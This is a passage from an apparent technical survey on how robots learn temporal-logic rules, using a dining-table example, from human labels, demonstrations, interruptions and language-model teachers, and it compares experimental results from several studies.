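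When a person changes their mind, the correction calls for a different operation, called update. Revision corrects a mistaken belief about an unchanged world, while update adjusts beliefs to a world that has changed. Eiter, Fink and colleagues compare the AGM postulates for revision with Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates for update in *On Properties of Update Sequences Based on Causal Rejection*. If the new information is compatible with the old beliefs, revision adds it to them. Update separately changes each possibility that the old beliefs allow, then collects the results.

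The difference can matter even if no labels conflict. Suppose the person has rejected both a plate on its own and r2 (bowl, plate, fork). Three clause sets fit these labels: F Bowl with the fork ban, F Bowl with the until clause, and all three clauses. The person then accepts r1.

- Revision keeps the candidates that accept r1. Only F Bowl ∧ G ¬Fork does, so the learner concludes that the person objects to forks.
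- Update drops the until clause from every candidate that has it. This leaves F Bowl ∧ G ¬Fork and F Bowl, so the learner doesn't know whether forks are allowed.

Revision is right if the person never cared about order, because the fork is then the only possible reason for rejecting r2. But if the person cared about order until yesterday, they may have rejected r2 for its order alone, so the rejection is no longer evidence about forks. Revision would then leave the robot with a ban that nobody asked for, and no conflict in the record would reveal the error.

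Eiter and colleagues study a more selective policy for conditional rules. A newer rule overrides an older one only in situations where both apply and conflict. If the older rule is "plate before bowl" and the newer one is "any order when no guests are present", the older rule still governs dinners with guests. This policy violates most of the AGM and update postulates that Eiter and colleagues could translate. It also requires the sequence of rules, which a learner that stores only its latest formula no longer has.

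Other theories let the agent reject an input. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls Success the most controversial of the six postulates. According to *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023), an agent might reject an input because its source lacks credibility or because it contradicts a deeply held belief. *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021) gives the usual replacement for Success, under which the agent either accepts the input or leaves its beliefs unchanged. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) studies agents that ignore any input that would destabilise their beliefs.

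For the table, an installer in a house with a toddler could mark G ¬Fork as fixed. The robot would then ignore an accepted run with a fork in it, but still learn from an accepted r1. This protects against labelling mistakes and against visitors who press buttons, but it also prevents the owner from removing the fork ban by labelling runs, even after the toddler has grown up. As a middle course, a learner can drop "r1 is unacceptable" without adopting "r1 is acceptable", which gives it a reason to ask about r1.

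If two teachers have equal standing, the later label shouldn't take priority just because it came later. When new information isn't more reliable than the old, *Dynamics of Beliefs* recommends either rejecting it or merging the two, and merging treats the sources as parallel. In a household where one person insists that the plate come first and the other doesn't care, merging might produce a formula that puts the plate first, which satisfies both.

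*Effective AGM Belief Contraction* (2024) shows that, in general, no program can compute the step of giving up a belief for logics such as LTL, and develops a computable construction for LTL. A learner with a finite list of candidate formulas avoids this problem because it can check them all.

### Adding a proposition or asking

The learner can also change the traces, which the responses so far leave as they are. If the verdict depends on whether guests are present, the learner needs a proposition Guests. Adding it gives the two runs of r1 different traces, and the formula Guests → (¬Bowl U Plate) then fits both labels.

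The extra proposition can mislead the learner if the labels are unbalanced. If guests were present only on Monday, the smallest formula that fits is ¬Guests, "there are no guests at the start". This formula accepts every dinner without guests and rejects every dinner with them. The learner needs an accepted run with guests present to rule it out.

Many irrelevant facts would also separate the two days. Suppose the robot can record ten unrelated yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is raining, and each is equally likely to be true or false on any day. About five of them will differ between Monday and Thursday and explain the labels as well as Guests does. After six labels on r1, not all the same, the expected number of irrelevant facts that still fit is about 0.3. A single contradiction therefore shows that something may be missing but is not enough to identify it.

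Robotics researchers have the same difficulty with reward functions, which score a robot's motion by features such as its distance from an object. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a person tries to teach a robot to keep away from their body, but the robot has no feature for that distance. None of its hypotheses explains the demonstration well, so its confidence is low. When the person starts from a different position, the same lesson looks like avoiding a laptop. The robot has a feature for that, so it learns to avoid the laptop instead. Similarly, if forks are put on the table only when there are guests, a learner without Guests could make the order of plate and bowl depend on forks.

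One remedy is to give less weight to corrections that the robot cannot explain. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), this reduced unintended learning without hurting performance on relevant corrections. This method doesn't identify the missing feature, though, and the paper notes that one correction is very little data for doing so. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes missing features from incorrect ones. It doesn't resolve how to tell whether the robot's low confidence comes from the features or from a wrong model of how people behave, and it leaves asking the person to future work.

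The responses treat Monday's rejection and Thursday's acceptance of r1 differently, because each presupposes a cause:

| Response | Rule for the order afterwards | Assumed cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated loss | usually none, because the formula is shorter | a rare slip, on either day |
| Probabilities with ε | probably none, by 7 to 2 | a rare slip under a fixed rule |
| Revision | none | Monday's label was wrong |
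| Update | none from Thursday on | the person changed their mind |
| Refusal | plate first | Thursday's label was wrong |
| Merging | plate first | two teachers, one of whom doesn't mind |
| New proposition | plate first if guests are present | the trace left something out |

Showing r1 to the person a third time can distinguish only some of these explanations. A rejection suggests that the Thursday label was a slip, unless there are guests again. An acceptance makes a slip on Thursday unlikely, but it fits a slip on Monday and a change of mind equally well, and those two require treating the rejected r2 differently. It is more useful to ask, "You rejected this on Monday. Was that a mistake?" If it was, the rejection of r2 still stands and points to the fork. If the person says "no, but I don't mind any more", the learner has to ask about r2 again. If the answer is "we had guests", the learner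 needs a new proposition, which it could not have found from the labels alone.

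## Experiments with simulated teachers and deliberately wrong labels

Researchers have to run a method hundreds of times to measure how many labels it needs or how often it ends with the right formula. Few people would label traces for that many runs, so researchers usually use a simulated teacher, a program that is given the true formula and labels each trace by evaluating the formula on it. Because the true formula is known, they can also check the final hypothesis against it exactly.

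Tests with simulated teachers measure speed, the number of labels and how often the learner recovers a known formula. They don't show whether a person would give the same labels. A program will judge any sequence of propositions, however odd, and always gives the same sequence the same label.

### Labels without mistakes

Roy and Huang ran their learner 5,540 times on 36 target formulas of sizes 2 to 7. For 20 targets, the learner could ask about any trace over three propositions. The other 16 belong to four small simulated worlds (an office with coffee and mail, a taxi, and two grids in which an agent needs a key to open a door), and the learner could ask only about traces possible in the target's world. Each run began with ten random labelled traces.

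Without hints, the learner found a formula equivalent to the target in every run in which it compared its hypothesis with all rivals, as the theorem predicts. It needed an average of 16.2 labels over free traces and 12.5 in the simulated worlds (Roy and Huang report 6.2 and 2.5 because they exclude the initial ten). Over free traces, the number grew slowly with the target's size, from 10.6 labels at size 2 to 20.9 at size 7. The worst run took 32 labels.

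The average of 2.5 further questions is probably too low. Some runs in the simulated worlds finished with only five labels in total, which is impossible if all ten initial traces count. Presumably several random executions were identical and counted as one, leaving fewer than ten initial labels.

Roy and Huang also tried a shortcut that compares the hypothesis with only three rivals per round and stops if none of them yields a question. It found the target in 64 to 100 of 100 runs over free traces and in 40 to 64 of 80 runs in the simulated worlds, depending on the order of the rivals. The failures happened because all three rivals agreed with the hypothesis on every possible trace, so the shortcut stopped before reaching a rival further down the list that disagreed.

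Roy and Huang tried their final check, which uses random traces, on these failures. Over free traces, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In the simulated worlds, 60 tests exposed 3 of 135, and 300 tests exposed 21. The formulas that passed disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of random executions, so the guarantee held. But a randomly moving agent seldom reaches the door with the key, while a robot acting on the formula may go straight there, so it could encounter the disagreement far more often than a random agent does.

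### What hints save and what they cost

The simulated teacher also gave hints. A coarse hint named a type of rule that covers the target, and a finer one named a requirement that the target implies. For "every a is followed by b at the next step", the finer hint was "every a is eventually followed by b". The learner used hints either to rank its rivals or to restrict its search. These are the results when it compared all rivals:

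| Hint | Use | Found, free traces | Labels | Found, simulated worlds | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 100 of 100 | 16.2 | 80 of 80 | 12.5 |
| correct, coarse | ranking | 100 of 100 | 16.0 | 80 of 80 | 12.4 |
| correct, coarse | restricting | 100 of 100 | 14.6 | 80 of 80 | 10.5 |
| wrong, coarse | ranking | 100 of 100 | 15.7 | 80 of 80 | 12.6 |
| wrong, coarse | restricting | 74 of 100 | 13.7 | 43 of 80 | 8.8 |
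| wrong, finer | restricting | 58 of 100 | 15.1 | not reported | |

The largest saving, 16%, is two labels per run, and the person has to answer a question to get it. Correct finer hints saved about as much on the targets that had such a hint. The averages for coarse hints include targets for which the teacher had no hint to give (10 of the 20 targets over free traces), so the saving on the rest must be larger.

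Wrong hints that restricted the search also reduced the number of labels, because the learner had fewer candidates to tell apart. It finished sooner but with the wrong formula, which would look like an improvement to someone who counted only the questions. Roy and Huang made the finer hints hard to detect by choosing, for each target, a false requirement that excluded as few short acceptable traces as possible. A person who speaks loosely may well state a similar requirement.

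Ranking looks like the better default for hints from people. It saved almost nothing when the learner compared all rivals, but with the three-rival shortcut, correct ranking hints raised the number of successful runs in the simulated worlds from 40 to 64 out of 80, and wrong ones didn't lower it.

### Time and formula size

To compare running times, Roy and Huang replaced their stored list of formulas with a SAT solver, which earlier learners used, and kept the rest of the program the same. For targets of size 7, a run took 8.8 seconds with the list and 22.4 seconds with the solver. The list was at least as fast at every size, though the difference was negligible for the smallest targets.

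Those runs allowed formulas of up to size 8. When Roy and Huang raised the limit to 9, a run with the list took 70 seconds and 3.5 gigabytes of memory. The solver used 0.6 gigabytes but finished only 2 of 8 runs within ten minutes. In all eight, it found a formula equivalent to the target long before it stopped, so a robot could have acted on that formula while the solver spent the remaining time excluding other ways of writing the same formulas.

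The size limit matters because every run relied on knowing the target's size to within one. The dining-table rule, F Bowl ∧ G ¬Fork ∧ (¬Bowl U Plate), has size 9 in Roy and Huang's count, which treats ¬Fork as one symbol. That is larger than any target they tested, and the same margin would require a limit of 10. A tighter limit on nesting would help, since none of the rule's temporal operators contains another.

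### Wrong labels

Roy and Huang's simulated teacher never errs, and a single wrong label would make their learner delete the target. If a person had an independent 5% chance of mislabeling each trace, 16 labels would all be correct only about 44% of the time, so the learner would miss the target in more than half of its runs.

Gaglione and colleagues tested wrong labels in 2021, using fixed sets of traces instead of questions. They generated 148 sets of 12 to 1,000 labelled traces from formulas common in practice, then copied each set and flipped up to 5% of the labels in the copy. They compared their learner, which tolerates a share κ of misclassified traces, with Neider and Gavran's solver, which has to fit every label, and limited each run to 15 minutes.

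| Learner | Timeouts, correct labels | Timeouts, flipped labels | Seconds, correct | Seconds, flipped | Size, correct | Size, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| must fit every label | 36 | 124 | 293 | 781 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| κ = 0.05 | 27 | 87 | 218 | 549 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| κ = 0.1 | 26 | 40 | 212 | 276 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| decision tree, κ = 0.05 | 7 | 38 | 75 | 282 | 30.9 | 56.6 |

A few flipped labels made the exact learner fail on five in six sets. Since some formula always fits, the program kept trying larger ones until it timed out. The user got no formula and no indication that the labels were wrong.

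With κ = 0.05, the tolerance equalled the noise rate, but 87 runs timed out. The true formula disagrees with every flipped label, which can account for the whole 5% tolerance, so the learner may have to search almost as far as the true formula. With κ = 0.1, it can stop at a shorter formula that gets another 5% wrong. This probably explains why doubling the tolerance removed half of the timeouts.

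The tolerant learner may also have been faster because it returned simpler formulas than the intended ones. Even with correct labels, κ = 0.1 reduced the average formula size from 3.8 to 2.6, although the tolerant learner had finished more of the hard cases. Gaglione and colleagues report times and sizes but not how often the learner recovered the formula behind the data. Several of their formulas have sizes between 5 and 9, so an average near 2.5 suggests that the learner often failed to recover them.

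The decision tree splits the traces with a small formula at each branch. It finished the most runs, but the formulas it encodes are far too long for a person to check clause by clause.

### Wrong traces

Fahim and colleagues corrupted the contents of the traces instead of the labels. In their main example, whenever the room is hot and occupied, an air conditioner must be on at the next step, G((hot ∧ Occ) → X AC). They altered one entry per trace, either Occ, hot or AC, within a stated stretch of the trace. Their learner is allowed to assume one wrong entry in each trace and also to misclassify up to a quarter of the traces.

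In three of four tests it returned G(AC → Occ), "whenever the air conditioner is on, the room is occupied". In the fourth it returned a complicated set of nested conditions about occupancy and the air conditioner. Fahim and colleagues acknowledge that the learned rule reverses the direction of the true one, but they consider it closer to the truth than the competing results. They judged this by inspection and leave a formal measure to future work. A simple count doesn't support their judgement. Three propositions allow 64 two-step traces, and G(AC → Occ) differs from the true rule on 42 of them. G(AC → F Occ), which a competing program returned in the first test, also differs from the true rule on 42.

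Six further tests used short standard formulas, five of them with one wrong entry per trace and one with up to four. The learner never recovered the true formula. Two of the results would make a practical difference at the dining table:

- The target G ¬x₀ became ¬x₀. As a ban on forks, "never a fork" would turn into "no fork at the first step", which every execution on an initially empty table satisfies.
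- The target F x₁ → (¬x₀ U x₁) became ¬x₀ U x₁. This is the difference between "if a plate ever arrives, it comes before the bowl" and a rule that also demands a plate.

In nine of the ten tests, the learned formula has fewer distinct sub-formulas than the true one, and in the tenth it has the same number. Because the method can reinterpret each trace and ignore up to a quarter of them, many short formulas qualify. The runs took between 0.05 and 73 seconds. The competing programs, including Gaglione and colleagues' learner, took at most 8.2 seconds and didn't recover any of the true formulas either.

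### A language model as the teacher

Researchers choose injected errors at random, whereas a real teacher's errors usually have a cause, such as a misread instruction. In *L*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2025), a language model labels the traces from a written description of the task. In the 2024 version of the paper, a robot on an 8-by-8 grid must avoid lava, reach a recharging tile and, if it gets wet, dry off before it recharges. The learner uses the description and two demonstrations to look for an automaton that expresses these rules.

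1. A SAT solver finds two small automata that fit the labels so far, and the learner picks a sequence of tiles on which they disagree.
2. The language model judges the sequence. The program forces the reply to end in "yes", "no" or "unsure". If the model is unsure, the learner adds no label.
3. After a fixed number of questions, at most 32, the learner takes the smallest automaton it can find and compares it with the demonstrations. It then starts another round.

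The comparison uses a method from *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021). A planner estimates how probable the demonstrated path would be for someone pursuing the candidate goal. The demonstrator slipped into water, then detoured to a drying tile although a shorter route to the recharger was open. This detour is improbable if the candidate goal lacks the drying rule. The program therefore adds a guessed label marking the sequence "water, recharge" as unacceptable, since this would make the detour more probable.

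These guesses from the demonstrations correct the language model by overriding its answers, because the program asks the model only when the stored labels contain no answer. The model does need correcting. In a published transcript, it accepts "recharge, water" because the sequence contains a recharging tile, without checking the other two rules.

Each automaton gets a score that adds its size to the improbability of the demonstrations, and a run succeeds if it reaches a score as low as the true automaton's. Without questions to the model, no run succeeded before the rounds ran out. Scores improved with more questions per round. Even with all three rules in the prompt, the learner needed 5 to 15 rounds, so the description alone was not enough either. Leaving out the drying rule made little difference to the SAT-based learner, since it could learn that rule from the demonstrations.

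Allowing "unsure" answers improved the results, most of all for a variant that used Angluin's automaton learner. That algorithm can't handle a missing answer, so the program turned "unsure" into "no". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues suggest that the variant also did worse because it asks many questions that barely matter, each with a risk of a false answer.

The evidence comes from one task, two demonstrations and Mixtral-8x7B, a model much weaker than current ones. A low score also doesn't guarantee the right rule. Many runs ended with the correct automaton, while others ended with one that was nearly indistinguishable from it on the demonstrations and the grid. The paper doesn't report how many runs were in each group.

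### A language model as the learner

A language model can also revise the hypothesis itself. Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, tested this on regular expressions, a notation for sets of strings in which `a(b|c)*`, for example, means an "a" followed by any number of b's and c's in any order. The model proposes an expression, and a program that knows the target returns strings that the expression misclassifies. This is the same exchange as in Camacho and McIlraith's loop, but with strings instead of robot behaviour.

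Difficulty depends on how deeply the repetitions are nested. In each cell, the model attempted 21 expressions three times:

| Nesting | Random labelled strings | Counterexamples | Counterexamples with reflection and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 92.1% | 100% |
| 3 | 27.0% | 61.9% | 77.8% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 23.8% | 38.1% |

In the reflection step, the model receives its previous reasoning along with the new counterexamples and has to explain what failed. In the repair step, a program checks each new expression against all the counterexamples so far and sends it back if it gets any wrong. A language model needs this check because it can contradict counterexamples that are in its input, whereas a SAT-based learner can only return formulas that fit. Without repair, success at nesting 2 fell from 18 of 21 expressions to 14.

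Liu and colleagues also varied the form of the counterexamples. A grouped counterexample such as `S[0-9]#run` stands for ten strings that all expose the same mistake. With grouped counterexamples, the model found 18 of 21 expressions at nesting 2 and 16 at nesting 3, compared with 10 and 11 with single strings. Each figure comes from one run per expression, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the model found more expressions with grouped counterexamples in every comparison at these levels and on a second set of expressions.

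A group is more like a sentence such as "never put the bowl down first" than like a label. The simulated teacher builds its groups by comparing the automata of the target and the proposal. A person at a dining table cannot do that but can say the sentence.

A stronger model gained less from the full method of counterexamples, reflection and repair. At nesting 3, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting succeeded on 75.0% of the expressions with random strings and 85.7% with the full method. GPT-oss-120B, the model used in most of the experiments, succeeded on 19.0% with random strings and 76.2% with the full method.

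### When the true rule was within reach

Well-chosen questions helped in both tests that involved language models. Liu and colleagues' model learned more from counterexamples than from random strings, and in the grid task, questions that separated two surviving automata worked at least as well as Angluin's. Roy and Huang's random checks in simulated worlds also suggest that randomly drawn traces can miss a wrong formula.

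The tests differ in whether the learner could reach the true rule. Roy and Huang's learner searched a class that contained every target, and it found all of them until a wrong hint confined it to a part of the class without the target. Gaglione and colleagues' learner can consider a formula of any size, given enough time, but it may stop at a short one within the tolerance long before it reaches the true one. Fahim and colleagues' learner has the same weakness. In the grid task, the learner could choose any rule that a finite automaton can express, and its preference for small automata helped because the true one was small. Liu and colleagues drew their targets from expressions that the models could write, but all except the strongest model still failed more often than not on the most deeply nested ones.

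Gaglione and colleagues flipped labels in large fixed sets, while Roy and Huang chose their questions well but used a teacher that made no mistakes. No test combined a few chosen questions with labels flipped at a known rate, which is roughly what happens when a careless person corrects a robot. The grid task comes closest, but nobody measured how often the language model's answers were wrong.

In all of these tests, the learner also had every proposition or symbol that the true rule mentions, so none of the tests could reproduce a complaint like the one about the face-down plate.

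## Studies in which people judge or interrupt a robot

Unlike simulated teachers, people get tired, misread the task and look away at the wrong moment, so a learner that needs 12 labels from a simulated teacher may need more from a person, or may settle on a different formula. The closest match to the simulated experiments is the 2020 study by Shah and colleagues, which tested one method on a simulated teacher and then on people.

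### Letting the robot choose what to show

The robot starts with two demonstrations and a probability for each candidate formula. It then carries out a run and asks the person whether it was acceptable. The learner chooses this run by uncertainty sampling, which means it picks a run for which the total probability of the candidates that accept it is as close as possible to one half.

In the dining table example, the belief assigns probability 0.7 to F Bowl ∧ G ¬Fork and 0.3 to the formula that also has the until clause. Both formulas accept plate then bowl, so that run's sum is 1. Both reject any run with a fork, so its sum is 0. A run that starts with the bowl has a sum of 0.7, so the robot performs that run. Either answer from the person then leaves one formula with almost all the probability.

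The method can also undo an over-strict belief. Suppose five more copies of d1 have raised the probability of the three-clause formula to about 0.93. The bowl-first run then has a sum of 0.07, but every other run still has a sum of 0 or 1, so the robot still asks about the bowl. If the person doesn't care about the order and accepts the run, this one label reverses the belief.

Shah and colleagues compared three ways of continuing after the two demonstrations. The robot could perform the run it was most uncertain about and have it judged, perform random actions and have those judged, or receive further demonstrations. The simulated task had up to five places to visit and up to five to avoid. The researchers ran 200 trials for each number of further executions from one to six, with a new true formula in each trial.

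They scored a formula by its similarity to the true one, the number of clauses the two share divided by the number that appear in either. The learner's score is the average over its candidates, weighted by their probabilities. Judgments of uncertain runs gave the highest median similarity, and their lead grew with the number of executions. Further demonstrations made the learner about as confident, but in formulas further from the true one. Random runs left it uncertain for longer, as one would expect if many of them broke several rules at once.

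The researchers drew the true formulas from probabilities developed for this kind of learner, so the simulation is probably easier for the learner than a household would be, since a person there may have a rule that the learner considers very unlikely. The similarity score can also overstate how well the learner has done. If the true formula has all three clauses, the belief of 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × ⅔, or about 0.77, although the formula the learner considers most likely would let the robot start with the bowl.

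### Twenty-seven people and a dinner table

In the user study, people taught a robot arm to move a dinner plate, a small plate, a bowl, a fork and a knife from one table to another. Shah and colleagues recruited 18 people for sessions in person and lost three of them to a hardware failure. The pandemic then moved the study online, where 12 more people gave their demonstrations by commanding the robot remotely and watched it over video. Eleven of the 27 had some experience with robots. Each participant taught one of two tasks:

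- Task 1: all five objects go on the table, with the dinner plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl, presumably because these three stack. The fork and knife can go down at any point.
- Task 2: the dinner plate goes down before the bowl, the fork and knife are optional, and the small plate must stay off the table.

Participants moved one object at a time and could not pick it up again. These rules allow 326 executions, of which 20 complete Task 1 and 19 complete Task 2. Each participant gave two demonstrations, judged three runs that the robot chose based on uncertainty, and then watched three test runs.

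| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 6 |
| Median similarity to the true formula | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| True formula ranked first | 14 | 2 |
| Top formula wrong by one clause | 4 | 2 |
| Top formula further off | 3 | 2 |

The median similarity over both tasks was 0.83. The paper's introduction gives an average of 0.86. The robot set the table correctly in all 81 test runs.

The perfect test record is weak evidence that the formulas were correct. When no teacher is available, the robot plans a run that satisfies as much of its belief as possible, so a learner that has inferred extra, incorrect rules also follows those and still sets an acceptable table. In Task 2, a robot that had wrongly inferred that forks are forbidden would pass by laying the plate and the bowl. The top-ranked formula was wrong for 11 participants, and no test run revealed the error.

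Task 2 was probably harder because of the optional objects. If a person includes the fork in one demonstration and omits it in the other, the demonstrations rule out both "there must be a fork" and "there must never be a fork". If the person omits it twice, "there must never be a fork" remains possible, and the learner has three verdicts to test it along with everything else still uncertain. But six people are too few to confirm that Task 2 was harder. If both tasks were equally hard, two or fewer successes among those six would still happen about one time in six.

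The study shows that people can teach a robot this way, but not that judging runs suits them better than repeating demonstrations, because only the simulation compared the two. Shah and colleagues also assumed that every verdict was right, and they don't report how often the verdicts agreed with the assigned task. The software recorded a verdict only after the robot had finished, so a participant who saw a mistake early had to wait to report it.

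The verdicts in Task 1 may have been unusually easy to give. If the plates and the bowl stack, placing them in the wrong order leaves a wrong stack, which the person can see on the finished table. If the objects stood side by side, the person would have to watch the whole run and remember it to judge a rule such as "plate before bowl".

### Judging simulated runs

*Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) presents LTLTalk, a tool that uses simulated runs. Performing runs on a real robot takes time and can break things. In LTLTalk, a robot moves over a grid of dry and wet tiles and picks up coloured shapes. The user types a command such as "take one red item from (7, 4)" and, if the tool can't interpret it, steers the robot through one example. LTLTalk then proposes a few formulas and shows simulated runs for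 the user to accept or decline.

For this command, the candidates include taking one red item, taking one item of any colour, taking every red item, and taking every red item after crossing a wet tile. LTLTalk first shows a grid with only a green triangle at (7, 4), which the robot picks up. The user declines, which rules out taking an item of any colour. The next grid has two red items, and the robot takes one without crossing water. The user accepts, which leaves only the intended formula, taking one red item. Because LTLTalk builds a new grid for each question, it can test situations that the example didn't contain. It also keeps the grids simple and the runs short so they are easy to judge.

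LTLTalk gets much of its information by assuming that the user does nothing unnecessary in the example. If a shorter beginning of the example had been enough, the user would have stopped there, so the learner treats every shorter beginning as a rejected trace. On the dining table, d1 would then come with two rejected traces, an empty table and a plate alone. Every clause set without F Bowl accepts at least one of these, so the one demonstration would reduce the 8 clause sets to 4, whereas without the assumption it would eliminate none.

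The assumption fails if the person added the bowl out of habit and would have accepted the plate alone. The learner then requires a bowl, and no later question can reveal the mistake, as with the wrong hints that restricted Roy and Huang's search.

Gavran and colleagues write about users throughout, but they recruited no participants. They wrote ten commands, each with an example and a known target formula, and ran the tool five times on each, because the solver can return different candidates. LTLTalk asked 2.4 questions per run on average and kept the imagined user waiting for 9.6 seconds in total. They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

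| Method | Target found, of 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Full method | 38 |
| Without questions, taking the top-ranked candidate | 15 |
| Without the typed description | 9 |
| Without rejecting shorter beginnings of the example | 16 |

The target was among the first five candidates in exactly 38 runs, and the questions identified it in all of them. When it was missing, the questions could only distinguish between wrong formulas. Two tasks failed in all five runs for this reason, because their formulas exceeded the size limit. The answers presumably always agreed with the target, so a user who makes no mistakes could expect 38 successful runs.

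One of these two tasks repeats the plate-and-bowl problem. The command was to get one item from (1, 2) and one from (3, 1), in either order. Even with a higher size limit, LTLTalk inferred that the item at (1, 2) had to come first, because the items were collected in that order in the example and the formula that requires the order is shorter. A second example solved the problem.

A wrong formula can affect later commands, because LTLTalk generalises the wording of each learned command to new ones. After learning to take one red item from (7, 4), it can also interpret "take every triangle item from kitchen". For each command, it shows a ranked list of possible executions, and the user's choice lowers the rank of bad interpretations. The benchmark had no participants, so it did not test whether people notice a bad interpretation in the list. *Planning and Specification Problems for Multi-Robot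 Systems, Powered by Formal Methods*, Gavran's 2022 doctoral thesis, repeats the benchmark, also without participants.

### Examples that people make up

LTLTalk relies on one example from the user and generates the rest itself. Its designers argue that ordinary users won't supply more than a few examples and get confused when asked to show how not to do a task. In *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026) tested how good people's examples are for program synthesis, in which a learner searches for a short program that fits pairs of inputs and outputs, much as a formula learner searches for a formula that fits labelled traces.

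The 39 participants, 25 with a computer science background and 14 without, read descriptions of six operations on lists of numbers, such as returning the last element, finding the largest, or checking whether a list is sorted. For each operation, they wrote up to ten examples they thought a computer would need, using as few as possible and putting the most informative first. They got no feedback. The study then tested whether five learning systems could infer each operation from the examples.

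Hocquette and colleagues tested each learned program's predictions on 2,000 new examples, where guessing would get half right. For each participant, they kept the score of whichever system did best, which favours the participants, and they corrected notation errors such as a semicolon in place of a comma. Even so, for most of the six operations, the participants' examples were not enough for any system to learn an accurate program. Randomly generated examples worked better. With examples written by a researcher who knew how the systems worked, at least one system reached 100% on every operation.

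So the systems could learn the operations, but the participants' examples limited what they learned. For example, someone who wants to teach "largest element" might write that 1, 2, 3 gives 3, which also fits "last element". Because they know which one they mean, they may not notice the ambiguity. Similarly, someone who always reaches for the plate first may not notice that their demonstrations suggest an order.

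Hocquette and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Khan, Mutlu and Zhu, in which people teaching a machine often started with extreme cases rather than cases close to the boundary between right and wrong. For temporal formulas, the cases close to the boundary are the near misses. If people choose examples of unacceptable runs the same way, they will tend to show runs that break several rules at once.

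The evidence is indirect because the operations involve recursion, which people find hard, and a household rule about plates may be easier to illustrate. The participants also worked without seeing any errors, whereas someone who corrects a robot sees what it got wrong. But the result supports Roy and Huang's decision to let the program construct the traces.

### When people step in

A person who interrupts a robot has to choose when to do so, but doesn't have to invent an example. Wang and colleagues studied this choice with data from 120 people, who each supervised a robot arm for an hour while it tried to put blocks into holes of matching shape and colour. Each participant saw 64 attempts and could grab the arm at any time. In some attempts the robot aimed slightly off target or at a hole of the wrong colour. The data contain 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections.

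Many of the corrections came very late in the motion. A follow-up, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026), uses only those from the first 90% of the planned motion, which leaves 876. If the two papers count corrections in the same way, about three quarters came in the last tenth.

A late stop doesn't violate the assumption that the record up to an interruption is a bad prefix, since any sequence that begins with a bad prefix is itself a bad prefix. But the record contains more steps, which makes it harder to identify which of them was wrong.

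The other assumption is that everything before the stop was acceptable. Suppose the robot places the bowl, the person hesitates, the robot adds the fork, and the person stops it:

∅, {Bowl}, {Bowl, Fork}

The person objects only to the bowl going first. If the learner assumes only that the record is a bad prefix, 6 of the 8 clause sets remain, including all four with the until clause. If it also takes the earlier silence as approval of ∅, {Bowl}, it drops those four, leaving two sets that ban the fork and don't constrain order. In Wang and colleagues' data, people let the robot continue for most of its path, so silence early in a run is weak evidence that a person approves.

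The study's incentives may have encouraged people to wait. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn a bonus for each successful attempt. The robot actually followed prepared paths, and everyone got the full bonus. Someone paid for successful attempts loses nothing by guiding the block into the hole at the last moment, whereas someone at home might stop a robot sooner to save a glass. Participants may also have noticed that the robot wasn't improving and stopped trying to teach it.

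Wang and colleagues then trained a model to predict whether and when someone would intervene. It used seven measurements of the robot's motion, including whether the arm was heading straight for the correct hole, how steadily it moved and how efficient its path was. It predicted interventions better than a model based on efficiency alone, the usual assumption in earlier work. Removing any one measurement made little difference, except that predictions often improved when the model ignored the arm's distance from the hole. People seem to react more to how the arm moves than to how close it is to the hole.

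The measurements partly reflect the robot's mistake, because an arm moving toward the wrong hole also isn't heading straight for the right one. They therefore don't show that people were objecting to the style of the motion. A formula learner would need to separate objections to style from objections to mistakes, because only a mistake gives a reason to change the formula.

### Which moment a stop refers to

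Despite its title, Wang's follow-up uses no temporal logic. "Temporal" refers to the order of moments in a recording, and the learner produces a score for how good each moment of the robot's behaviour is. The paper is still useful because it compares several assumptions about what a correction says about the moments around it:

- The person's motion is better than the one the robot had planned, either as a whole or point by point.
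- The robot's behaviour gets steadily worse until the person stops it.
- The behaviour improves up to some unknown moment and then gets worse until the stop.

For the last two, the learner can compare either only neighbouring moments or all pairs of moments. Wang tested how well each version located the correct hole and predicted the time left until the person stepped in. The location error measures how far the estimated position is from the true one, and is 0 when they match.

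| Assumption | Error in locating the hole | Error in predicting the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Person's motion better, as a whole | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Person's motion better, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Steadily worse, neighbouring moments | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Steadily worse, all pairs | 0.22 | 1.14 s |
| Better, then worse, neighbouring moments | 0.24 | 1.11 s |
| Better, then worse, all pairs | 0.50 | 1.20 s |

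The person's own motion, compared point by point, was the best guide to what they wanted, and the moments before the stop best predicted when they would step in. For those moments, comparing neighbouring moments worked better than comparing all pairs, so a stop seems to be better evidence about local changes than about how the beginning of the run compares with the end. This is another reason not to treat the early part of an interrupted run as approved.

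A temporal formula implies something closer to the third assumption, because a run is acceptable up to a particular step, such as the bowl touching the table, and can't be rescued after it. The assumption of steady decline did better in this test, possibly because of the task. An arm moving towards the wrong hole gets gradually further from where it should be, and no single event ruins the run. The test also left out corrections from the last tenth of the motion, which are probably the majority. Someone would have to repeat the comparison on a task with distinct events, such as setting a table, before a formula learner could rely on the result.

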